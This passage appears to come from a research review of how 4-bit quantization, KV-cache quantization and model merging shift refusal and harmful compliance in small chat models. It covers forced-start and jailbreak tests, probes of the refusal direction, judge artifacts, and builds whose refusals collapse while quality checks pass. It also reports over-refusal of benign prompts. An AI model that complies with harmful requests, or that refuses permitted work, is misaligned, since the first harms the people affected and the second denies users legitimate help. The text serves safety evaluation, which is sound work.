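In the forced start, Kaya took the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests from a copy of the same model that no longer refused, and let the model continue from there. In the free start, the model wrote its own reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts from the beginning. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the request asked. The *shift* is the difference between the two builds' rates, and *churn* is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction.

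An 8-bit build served as the null, showing how much change to expect from a perturbation that should not matter. It predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of its forced-start replies were identical to the original's in the three models. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, while the rates of harmful output changed by at most about one percentage point. Running the original twice gave identical text every time, so the software did not cause these differences.

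At 4 bits, churn was 18.0% in Qwen2.5-3B and 18.5% in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-3B, 68 replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful, a shift of $(68-33)/562=6.2$ points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the shift was zero. Counting only the replies that became harmful would make quantization appear to damage both models.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows the change in percentage points from each original model to its default 4-bit build. The first three numeric columns cover harmful compliance, and the last two cover refusals of benign requests.

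| Model | Forced start, judge | Forced start, human labels | Jailbreak prompts | Benign, jailbreak style | Benign, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 | +5.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 | −8.6 | +1.2 |

Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply more often after quantization. The increase was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by the human labels. Much of the gap comes from replies that reached the 128-token limit, many of which began with a disclaimer and were cut off just as they started to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, while the human labels also included replies that had clearly begun to deliver it.

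The direction of this shift is fairly certain, but the estimate of 19.4 points is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya, the only annotator for the main labels, labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two builds' replies different labels. Kaya did not know which build wrote which reply. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the original's was harmful in 9, which contributes just 4.4 points to the estimate. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. In the larger part of that sample, each pair represented about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so a net difference of about five pairs produced most of the estimate.

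The shift also seems to depend on a strongly compliant opening. When Kaya used the generic opening "Sure, here is" on the same requests, the increase fell to 4.3 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

Quantizing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits had the opposite effect, lowering its compliance with the jailbreak prompts from 45.0% to 34.8%, while quantizing it to 8 bits lowered compliance by only 1.3 points. The 4-bit build also refused more benign requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so its lower compliance may not be purely an improvement. The comparison on benign requests was exploratory, with 210 prompts and no correction for multiple tests.

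The 4-bit build complied with 34.8% of harmful prompts and 84.8% of benign ones, down from 45.0% and 90.5% for the original. A shifted refusal threshold would produce about the same two drops. If the scores for each set of prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, the harmful and benign sets are 1.44 standard deviations apart in the original and 1.42 apart in the 4-bit build. This is only a rough check because the judge used different instructions for the two sets, but it suggests that the build became more reluctant to comply in general and no better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones.

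Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either main test, but quantization may still have made it slightly more compliant. It complied with slightly more jailbreak prompts, and its refusal rate on the benign look-alikes fell by 8.6 points. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, its compliance rate rose by 3.8 points, with an interval that excludes zero.

### The size of the error or its pattern

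4-bit quantization adds an error matrix $E$ to each weight matrix $W$. To test whether any error that large would make Llama more cautious and Qwen more compliant, Kaya built models with artificial errors of the same size. The mirrored build used $W-E$. Shuffled builds rearranged the real errors within each group of 64 weights, and Gaussian builds replaced them with random noise. Further builds used half or double the real error.

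| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

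Reversing the error $E$ reversed the sign of the estimate, and a larger error gave a larger shift. This is expected if the errors are small enough for their effects to add up, because the margin then changes by roughly $\langle g,E\rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Reversing $E$ changes the sign of that product, halving $E$ halves it, and the effects of random errors average out to zero.

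The results support Kaya's conclusion that each shift depends on the specific rounding error, but they don't show that rounding errors as a class affect refusal differently from random ones. For Llama, the six random controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real build is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so it could be an extreme draw from the same distribution. For Qwen2.5-3B the distance is about 2.8 standard deviations, which is stronger evidence, but still from only six draws. Kaya's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of random errors.

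Some evidence also suggests that certain kinds of error make Llama more likely to refuse. Its shuffled builds averaged a shift of −4.8, almost half the real shift. Its build in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, had a jailbreak compliance rate 16.0 points lower, although that format's errors were nearly at right angles to those of the default build. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift keeps the same sign when the error is reversed.

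The other formats matter more to someone choosing a build. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model. Q4_K_M's extra bits don't explain why Qwen2.5-3B didn't shift, because a round-to-nearest build of that model with the same 5.00 bits per weight still shifted by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M did change 15.8% of the labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% for Llama, but in no consistent direction.

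A check of general text prediction could also miss the change. The half-error Llama predicted the original model's harmless replies almost as well as the original did, losing 0.005 in average log-probability per token, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya then looked for the shifts inside the models by measuring how far the hidden state just before the reply (or, in the forced start, just before its continuation) lay along the original model's refusal direction. If movement along this direction explains the behaviour, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B should score lower than its original in the forced start, and 4-bit Llama should score higher than its original on the jailbreak prompts.

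The average projection fell by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 0.13 in Llama, and it moved the opposite way in the mirrored builds. But the projection also moved by similar amounts where behaviour stayed the same. In Qwen2.5-3B, a Gaussian control lowered it by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. The ordinary 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 on the jailbreak prompts, almost twice as much as in the forced start, with no significant change in compliance. Llama's double-error build had the largest shift towards refusal of all, but its projection fell by 0.33.

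Across all builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 for Llama, which was barely significant ($p=0.047$). Much of the fall in Qwen2.5-3B's projection may be a response to noise. The mirrored error raised the projection by only 0.13, so averaging the real and mirrored effects leaves a drop of about 0.34 that doesn't depend on the error's sign.

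The test used harmful prompts only, so it can't show whether harm separation changed.

### Changes that come from the judge

A study can also find a safety change that exists only in its measurements. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out when this happens. Let $r$ be the original model's true refusal rate, $h$ the share of its refusals that a detector catches, and $a$ the share of its other replies that the detector wrongly counts as refusals. With $r'$, $h'$ and $a'$ for the quantized model, their result amounts to

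$$\text{measured change}=(h-a)(r'-r)+r'(h'-h)+(1-r')(a'-a).$$

If the detector is equally inaccurate on both models, only the first term remains. The measured change is then smaller than the true one but has the same sign, provided the detector is better than chance. The other terms can produce a measured change even when the true refusal rates are equal. For example, suppose both models refuse 60% of requests, but the quantized one words its refusals differently, so the detector catches 90% of the original model's refusals and only 80% of the quantized model's. With no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48%.

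*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can keep refusing but drop the stock phrases that a keyword search detects, though the researchers saved memory by discarding stored attention data instead of rounding weights. By keyword search, refusals by Qwen2.5-3B fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a trained classifier found 99.0% before and 99.5% after. A person read 56 replies on which the two methods disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53.

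Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on AdvBench. Their first keyword detector caught only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample, partly because it missed curly apostrophes and searched only the first 200 characters. With a corrected detector, the refusal rate fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points when the models were quantized to 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. Some of the replies no longer counted as refusals were harmless, and others were refusals that the detector had missed.

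For the calibration, Abbas and colleagues sorted the replies into four categories by the verdicts of the detector and a guard model, then used the human labels to estimate the share of each category that was really harmful. They assumed that this share was the same before and after quantization, which the study's own argument calls into question. If it were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the whole increase in harmful replies would disappear, and there are too few human labels to rule that out. WildGuard, used as a separate check, also flagged more replies as harmful at 4 bits (up 3.9 points), so the increase is probably real. The corrected detector showed a significant loss of refusals in only four of the eight models, with the largest loss, 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B.

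Quantizing to 8 bits doesn't always leave refusal unchanged. At 8 bits, that model refused 9 to 10 percentage points more often than the original. The method, LLM.int8(), also rounds the inputs to each layer as the model runs, whereas Kaya's builds rounded only weights. It also made replies depend on which other prompts were in the same batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the 520 prompts, only 4% of the 8-bit replies stayed identical and 35 refusal labels changed. At 16 bits, 92% of replies stayed identical and one label changed.

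Incoherent output can also make compliance scores misleading. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that compliance by the small Qwen3-1.7B on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits. But 42% of the 4-bit model's replies were highly repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for an insult, for example, it looped through variations on the word "insinuate". The judge may have counted such text as compliance because it wasn't a refusal, so the higher score doesn't show that the model gave useful harmful answers more often.

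The larger Qwen3-4B remained coherent. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 4.3 points with plain 4-bit quantization and fell by 3.7 with AWQ, but on 300 prompts neither change clearly exceeds noise. An 11.0-point rise in compliance with deceptive requests is more convincing. The choice of judge and set-up affected compliance more than quantization did. The original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of requests in the main test, but with 35.9% in another experiment in the same paper that used SORRY-Bench's own judge and a different set-up. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that adding text to a prompt could widen the gap between the original and the 4-bit build, so average results on ordinary prompts may understate what a deliberate attacker could do.

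### Rounding the attention cache

A build can lose refusals without any change to its weights if the server quantizes its key-value cache. This cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, that the model computes for every token in each attention step, so that the software doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. The cache grows with the conversation, and some servers store it with fewer bits to save memory. Testing the weights at full precision can't reveal the effect, because it comes only from the server's settings.

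Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of each model's refusals that turned into compliance when its KV cache was quantized. With a 4-bit cache, the share was 0.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B was nearly unaffected at 3 bits but lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits. Any single number of bits that was safe for every model used far more memory than some of them needed.

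Xu and colleagues call the collapse "silent", which fits Mistral much better than Qwen. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Qwen's rose 1,803-fold with a 6-bit cache, and its ability to follow simple instructions also collapsed, so a basic quality check would have detected the problem. The refusal measure also counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so a model with many changes in both directions but no net shift, such as Kaya's Llama in the forced start, would still appear to have lost refusals.

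One explanation for the lost refusals is that a few entries of the cached key and value vectors have much larger ranges than the rest. Suppose one entry varies over a range of 150 and another, important for refusal, over a range of 10. If they share a 4-bit scale, the gap between representable values is 10, so the second entry keeps only one or two distinct values. Giving small groups of entries their own scales should help, and in Gemma at 2 bits it reduced the lost refusals from about 92% to 2.7%. It did almost nothing for Qwen at 4 bits. Storing the cache for Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%, so nearly all the damage began in those layers.

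Even an 8-bit cache can weaken refusal, depending on its number format. In vLLM, a widely used server program, one 8-bit floating-point format turned 30.3% of Qwen's refusals into compliance, and another turned 7.1%. In a simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit values changed only 0.2%.

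## Whether internal measurements identify quantized models that refuse less

Testing the replies of every quantized build is slow because each build has to write them and a judge has to label them. Recording hidden states takes one pass through the model per prompt. If some internal measurement changed whenever refusal did, a developer could use it to screen dozens of builds and test only the suspicious ones. Kadadekar looked for such a measurement and didn't find one, though the study's comparisons are weaker than they first appear.

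### Builds that kept their quality but lost refusals

The study covers 51 combinations of model and format. These include six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each at up to seven GGUF precisions, and 11 other builds at 4 bits, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. Kadadekar scored each combination on ordinary tasks, such as summarization and coding, and on refusal, truthfulness and bias. The main quality score is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a reply with a reference answer.

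Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. For a near-hidden danger, quality can fall by up to 5 points. Nine builds were hidden dangers and one was a near-hidden danger.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
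| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Someone who checked only quality would probably have approved all ten. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed on safety, but a quality check would have caught them because their quality collapsed too. No GGUF build at Q4_K_M or higher precision was a hidden danger, which agrees with Kaya's finding that Q4_K_M shifted neither of two models.

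Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model, and all 36 pairs of metrics gave a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. If quality and safety were unrelated, any given pair would show mixed signs across the six models about 97% of the time, so this result is less striking than it sounds. It is still a good reason not to use quality as a substitute for a safety test.

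The refusal losses need some caution because they seem to come from a keyword search. The largest change that the main judge model found in any GPTQ build was 51.4 points, too small to account for the 68.2-point loss. The same judge found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S build, so the Llama build in that format would miss the ten-point cutoff on the judge's labels. Kadadekar reports that relabelling 11,470 items with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed the category of none of the ten builds, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point figure.

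The baseline is a more serious problem. The number of builds in each format implies that the unquantized models belong to the GGUF series, which Kadadekar ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other software. Programs can apply a chat template differently or leave it out, and Zhao and colleagues observed that a chat model refuses far less without the template tokens after the request. Some of the large refusal losses could therefore come from the change of software. The 8-point gains in quality are also odd, since rounding weights would not normally improve a model that much. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya compared AWQ and GPTQ builds with the original in the same software, and compliance with jailbreak prompts rose by 1.0 point for AWQ and fell by 5.2 points for GPTQ. Kaya's prompts differed from Kadadekar's, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it makes refusal losses of more than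 20 points in the same model look suspicious.

### Four internal probes

Kadadekar then examined the internals of 17 models: the six originals and the 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. Here "probe" means any internal check, not just a trained classifier.

The first probe measured how much quantization changed the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply, and it didn't distinguish hidden dangers from other builds ($p=0.606$). A calibration probe, which tracked changes in the model's confidence more broadly, did no better.

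The third probe compared each build's refusal direction with the original's, which gave the cosine similarities above 0.97 mentioned earlier. Even builds whose refusal rate had fallen by more than 60 points scored that high, so this probe didn't distinguish the dangerous builds from the rest either.

For the last probe, Kadadekar ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and selected the 5% of neurons in each tested layer whose activity differed most between them. These "safety-associated" neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others ($p<5\times10^{-7}$), but the difference was just as large in harmless builds as in dangerous ones. It may also have little to do with safety, because neurons selected this way tend to be very active, and very active neurons show more error if it is measured in absolute terms.

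These null results are weak evidence that internal measurements can't work. Only the 11 quantized builds can be compared, and seven of them were hidden dangers. The other four were the builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the two 1.5B builds had also failed on safety. Because both groups contained safety failures, even a probe that detected lost refusals perfectly could have done badly.

The cosines are more informative than the significance tests. If the refusal losses are real, a cosine similarity above 0.97 doesn't guarantee that a quantized model still refuses.

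### The Refusal Template Stability Index

A screen based on the wording of refusals did better. Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases, and Kadadekar found that builds with large refusal losses also worded their remaining refusals less consistently. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four changes from the original model:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
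- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which is high when many are about equally common
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

Kadadekar takes the size of each change, ignoring its sign, and rescales it so that the smallest in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The index is a weighted sum of the rescaled changes $\phi_i$:

$$\mathrm{RTSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,\qquad w_i\propto |r_i|,$$

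where $r_i$ is the correlation between that feature's change and the loss of refusals across the study. The correlation was −0.78 for the rate of different openings, −0.66 for length and 0.56 for the share of the most common opening, so the first of these gets the most weight of the three. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening lost 33.5 points of its share and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. The build scored 0.43.

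With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 quantized builds, including all ten hidden and near-hidden dangers, and placed the other 23 in the low-risk group. The remaining 12 flagged builds met neither definition, although at least two of them had failed on safety as well as quality. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate has a lower bound of 0.72, but this assumes the ten builds are independent. They come from only five models, so the real uncertainty is larger.

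Kadadekar also tested the index on the same data used to set its weights and cutoff. Repeating the calculation 45 times, each time leaving out one build when setting the weights and scales, gave the same result. But the four features and the cutoff never changed, and other builds of the same model usually remained in the data. Kadadekar therefore recommends recalibrating the index before using it elsewhere.

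The rate of different openings alone identified nine of the ten dangerous builds. The change in refusal rate reportedly identified only eight, which is strange because a build counts as dangerous only if its refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Ranking builds by that drop should put all ten near the top, so this baseline probably uses a different measure of refusal.

Calculating the index requires replies to harmful prompts, and anyone who has those replies can count the refusals directly. The index could still serve as a second check when the refusal count is unreliable. It would also flag a build that refuses just as often but with different wording, as Qwen2.5-3B did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

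### How much a refusal direction moves

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that quantization leaves the refusal direction almost unchanged. They compressed Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by quantization, using AWQ and LLM.int8(), and by pruning, which sets weights to zero. The cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.99 to 0.996 after quantization and 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. The best direction in the quantized models was also at the same layer and token as in the original models.

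In the Llama 2 results, erasing the refusal direction still made compressed models answer many more harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safe because they keep the original refusal mechanism. However, they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so they don't show that the quantized models refused as often as before.

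The pruning results also weaken the evidence for a link between direction and refusal. In two pruned versions of Llama 2, the direction had nearly the same cosine similarity to the original model's, 0.351 and 0.337. Yet attack success on plain harmful requests was 17% in the first and 60% in the second, compared with 16% in the original. Many of the low cosines compare directions from different layers or tokens, which would differ somewhat even in an unmodified model. In the one pruned model where the layer and token stayed the same, the similarity was 0.90.

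Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, objects that these figures mean little without the number of prompts, because even two estimates of the same direction differ by chance. If a researcher splits $n$ prompts per class in half and estimates the direction from each half, the expected similarity is roughly

$$\mathbb E[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\rho^2}{d},$$

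where $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $\rho$ is the distance between the class means, divided by the typical scatter in one entry.

Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find the direction, although Varshney writes that they don't report $n$. With Varshney's estimates of $\rho$, taken from a smaller model, the formula gives 0.967 or 0.987, depending on how $\rho$ changes with model size. The reported 0.996 is above both, so the objection is weak here.

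It applies more strongly to Kadadekar's "above 0.97". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Varshney measured a cosine similarity of 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits, in simulated quantization. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had an average similarity of 0.9803, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so quantization had probably turned the direction slightly. Even so, a similarity of 0.9647 would reduce the separation along the old direction in the earlier worked example only from 4 to 3.86, which is unlikely to explain a collapse in refusals.

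Other internal comparisons also found only small changes. According to Varshney, Duan tested frozen probes on quantized models 840 times and found median AUROC losses of 0.002 to 0.006. Raju measured drift in 16 language models by ranking all pairs of prompts by distance before and after quantization and comparing the rankings. Raju reports average drift of 0.74% at 8 bits and 3.6% at 4 bits in the main text, but 2.1% and 6.2% in the appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. Both 4-bit figures are much lower than the 25.1% drift that instruction tuning caused in Raju's other experiment. Raju's prompts were factual statements, descriptions, instructions and small talk, so the figures don't measure how quantization affected the separation between harmful and benign requests.

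### Reading safety words before the reply

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose an internal test designed for this purpose. It builds on a technique from Gurnee and colleagues called the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ usually affects the final hidden states:

$$J_\ell=\operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

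The average covers 100 ordinary texts and every pair of tokens in which $t'$ is at or after $t$. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ before converting it into word scores gives a rough list of words the model might use next or later in the reply.

The procedure takes the hidden states at the last token before the reply and lists the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each layer. It then counts how many of them are in a fixed list of 170 safety words in several languages, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and adds up the counts across layers. SafetyAUC is the AUROC of that total. A similar score, ComplAUC, uses words such as "sure", "step" and "guide". "Safety Headroom" combines them, and its change after quantization is

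$$\Delta\mathrm{SH}=\Delta\mathrm{SafetyAUC}-\Delta\mathrm{ComplAUC},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the quantized score minus the original. A negative value means that the safety words distinguish harmful prompts less well, or that compliance words have become relatively more common on harmful prompts.

Prosvirnin and colleagues used better prompt sets than most. They compared 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT with 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, so alarming vocabulary alone should not produce a high score. They tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, including a Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed and SafeRL, a Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. At 8 bits, no model's SafetyAUC changed by more than 0.011. The table compares the original models with the 4-bit versions.

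| Model | SafetyAUC, original | Change at 4 bits | Headroom change | Harmful replies, original → 4-bit | Refusals, original → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.000 | −0.013 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | −0.041 | −0.088 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | −0.004 | −0.052 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | −0.006 | −0.044 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
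| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 0.976 | +0.003 | 0.000 | 34.5% → 32.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | +0.086 | +0.073 | 90.4% → 87.5% | 0% → 0% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues say that the test can reveal damage before it appears in a model's replies. Their main example is Qwen3-1.7B, whose SafetyAUC fell while its harmful replies became slightly rarer. But none of the six models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits, so the study contains no 4-bit failure that the test could have predicted. The fall in Qwen3-1.7B's SafetyAUC could be an early warning that would matter under a stronger attack, or a false alarm. Prosvirnin and colleagues propose withholding a build when either score falls by a statistically significant amount, and the three ordinary Qwen models would be candidates for withholding based on Headroom. They recalculate the lens for each build, which adds some estimation error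 that their confidence intervals don't include.

The test also does not clearly measure recognition of harm. Its word list mixes judgements, such as "illegal", with words used to refuse, such as "apologize", and the test reads these words at the position where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect whether the model will refuse. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen3-4B cut SafetyAUC from 0.973 to 0.593. Prosvirnin and colleagues infer that this model barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it may only have stopped preparing to refuse them.

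In the paper's own figures, quantizing this model to 4 bits left its refusal rate at zero and lowered the average number of safety words on harmful prompts from 18.5 to 15.2. SafetyAUC rose because the number on harmless prompts fell further, from 19.1 to 13.5. These results don't support the paper's claim that quantization partly restored the model's safety words and refusals.

### Why refusals can disappear while the direction stays the same

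A refusal direction is the difference between two averages, so it leaves out much that could affect a reply. Both classes can shift along it by the same amount, as in the earlier worked example, and the cosine will still be exactly 1. Averages also hide variation between prompts. If rounding pushes some harmful prompts one way and others the opposite way, the errors mostly cancel in the mean, even though the model stops refusing some of those prompts. Several more specific explanations are possible, and researchers have tested some far more thoroughly than others.

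**Weaker activation along the direction.** Harmful prompts may still activate the refusal direction, but too weakly to cause a refusal. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* found this in models that compress a long prompt before processing it, and steering the compressed representation brought refusals back almost to normal. But steering can also make an unimpaired model refuse, so this doesn't prove what caused the loss. For quantized weights, the evidence is mostly correlational and not very encouraging. Varshney found that projections onto the direction shrank by about 7% at 4 bits, but Kaya found that they also shifted in builds whose behaviour hadn't changed.

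**Changes in later layers.** The model could represent a harmful request as before but fail to refuse it, because quantization has also altered the layers that turn that representation into a refusal. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar pattern in models that process images. Quantization changed the circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task, but left the surviving features better aligned than pruning did. This explanation remains largely untested for refusal in quantized chat models. A researcher could test it by copying the original model's hidden states into a quantized version that has stopped refusing, as Lee and colleagues did after fine-tuning. If refusals returned only when the copied layer was near the output, the later layers would be the likely cause.

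**Close decisions.** Rounding errors can flip a refusal when the model only slightly favoured refusing, though the best evidence for this comes from decisions other than refusals. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, a 27-billion-parameter decision model in Q4_K_M changed its answer on only 4 of 19,233 questions where the original had been at least 90% confident. But noise that pushes equally in both directions gives each refusal at most a 50% chance of flipping, so it can't remove more than half of them. The refusal rates of three of Kadadekar's builds fell by more than 55 percentage points. Unless the measurements are wrong, something must have pushed those models systematically towards answering.

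Rounding might damage the few directions that matter for refusal more than the rest. Xu and colleagues have the best evidence for this, but it covers only quantization of the attention cache. At the most sensitive layer, the cache error projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction in one model than in another, and storing sensitive layers at higher precision restored most of Qwen's refusals. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts on XSTest, up from 2.0%, and complied with more than half of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. A model that makes both errors has lost much of its ability to treat harmful and harmless requests differently, and finding that the average direction is stable would not reveal this loss.

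Any of these explanations must also allow for cases where quantization makes models safer. *Compressed but Compromised?* found that moderate quantization, down to 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks.

Kadadekar's largest refusal losses may come from a different chat template rather than from quantization. For the internal probes, Kadadekar compared the AWQ and GPTQ builds with original weights loaded through the same library, but the refusal losses seem to use baselines from Ollama. In that case, the refusal direction would have stayed the same because quantization had changed little inside the model. Running the refusal test on the original weights in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would show how much of the loss remains.

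## Merging models

A merged model contains what another model learned in training, which may include complying with harmful requests, whereas a quantized model differs from the reference model only by rounding errors.

Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless model, because the units inside each network are in an arbitrary order. Fine-tuned copies of the same model keep its order and stay close to it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, give a bound on how much worse the average of two models can be:

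$$\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal L(\theta_1)+\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big)\le \frac{K}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $K$ limits how sharply the loss curves. The bound applies to whatever data the loss covers. If that data is code and medical questions, it gives no assurance about refusals.

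### Four ways to merge

Let $\theta_0$ be the original model's weights and $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ the task vector of source $i$. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write a merge as

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i f(\tau_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly each source counts and $f$ depends on the method.

For example, an original model might have two weights, both 1.00. One fine-tuned copy grades how harmful a prompt is, and its task vector is (0.02, 0.01). Another copy refuses harmful prompts, and its task vector is (−0.04, 0.08). The two vectors are at right angles, and the refuser's is four times as long. Even so, fine-tuning raised the first weight in the grader and lowered it in the refuser.

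**Linear merging** averages the weights, giving 0.99 and 1.045. Each source contributes exactly half of its task vector.

**SLERP** moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. For a fraction $t$ of the way and an angle $\omega$ between the two sets of weights,

$$\theta_{\text{merge}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,\theta_1+\frac{\sin(t\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,\theta_2 .$$

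Halfway along, this gives 0.9905 and 1.0455, almost the same as linear merging. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that the angle is usually tiny.

**TIES** first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector (the example skips this step). Then it sums the changes to each weight and keeps the sign of the total. For the first weight, the total is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so TIES keeps the negative sign. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. For the first weight, only the refuser's −0.04 qualifies, so the weight becomes 0.96. The second becomes 1.045, as before. Measured along the grader's task vector, linear merging keeps half of what the grader learned, but TIES moves the model 0.7 times that vector's length in the opposite direction.

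**DARE** deletes entries of each task vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes half of them, it doubles the others. DARE-TIES then resolves sign conflicts as TIES does. The refuser's entry determines the first weight whenever it survives, but in a quarter of draws only the grader's entry survives and determines the weight instead.

### One unsafe source

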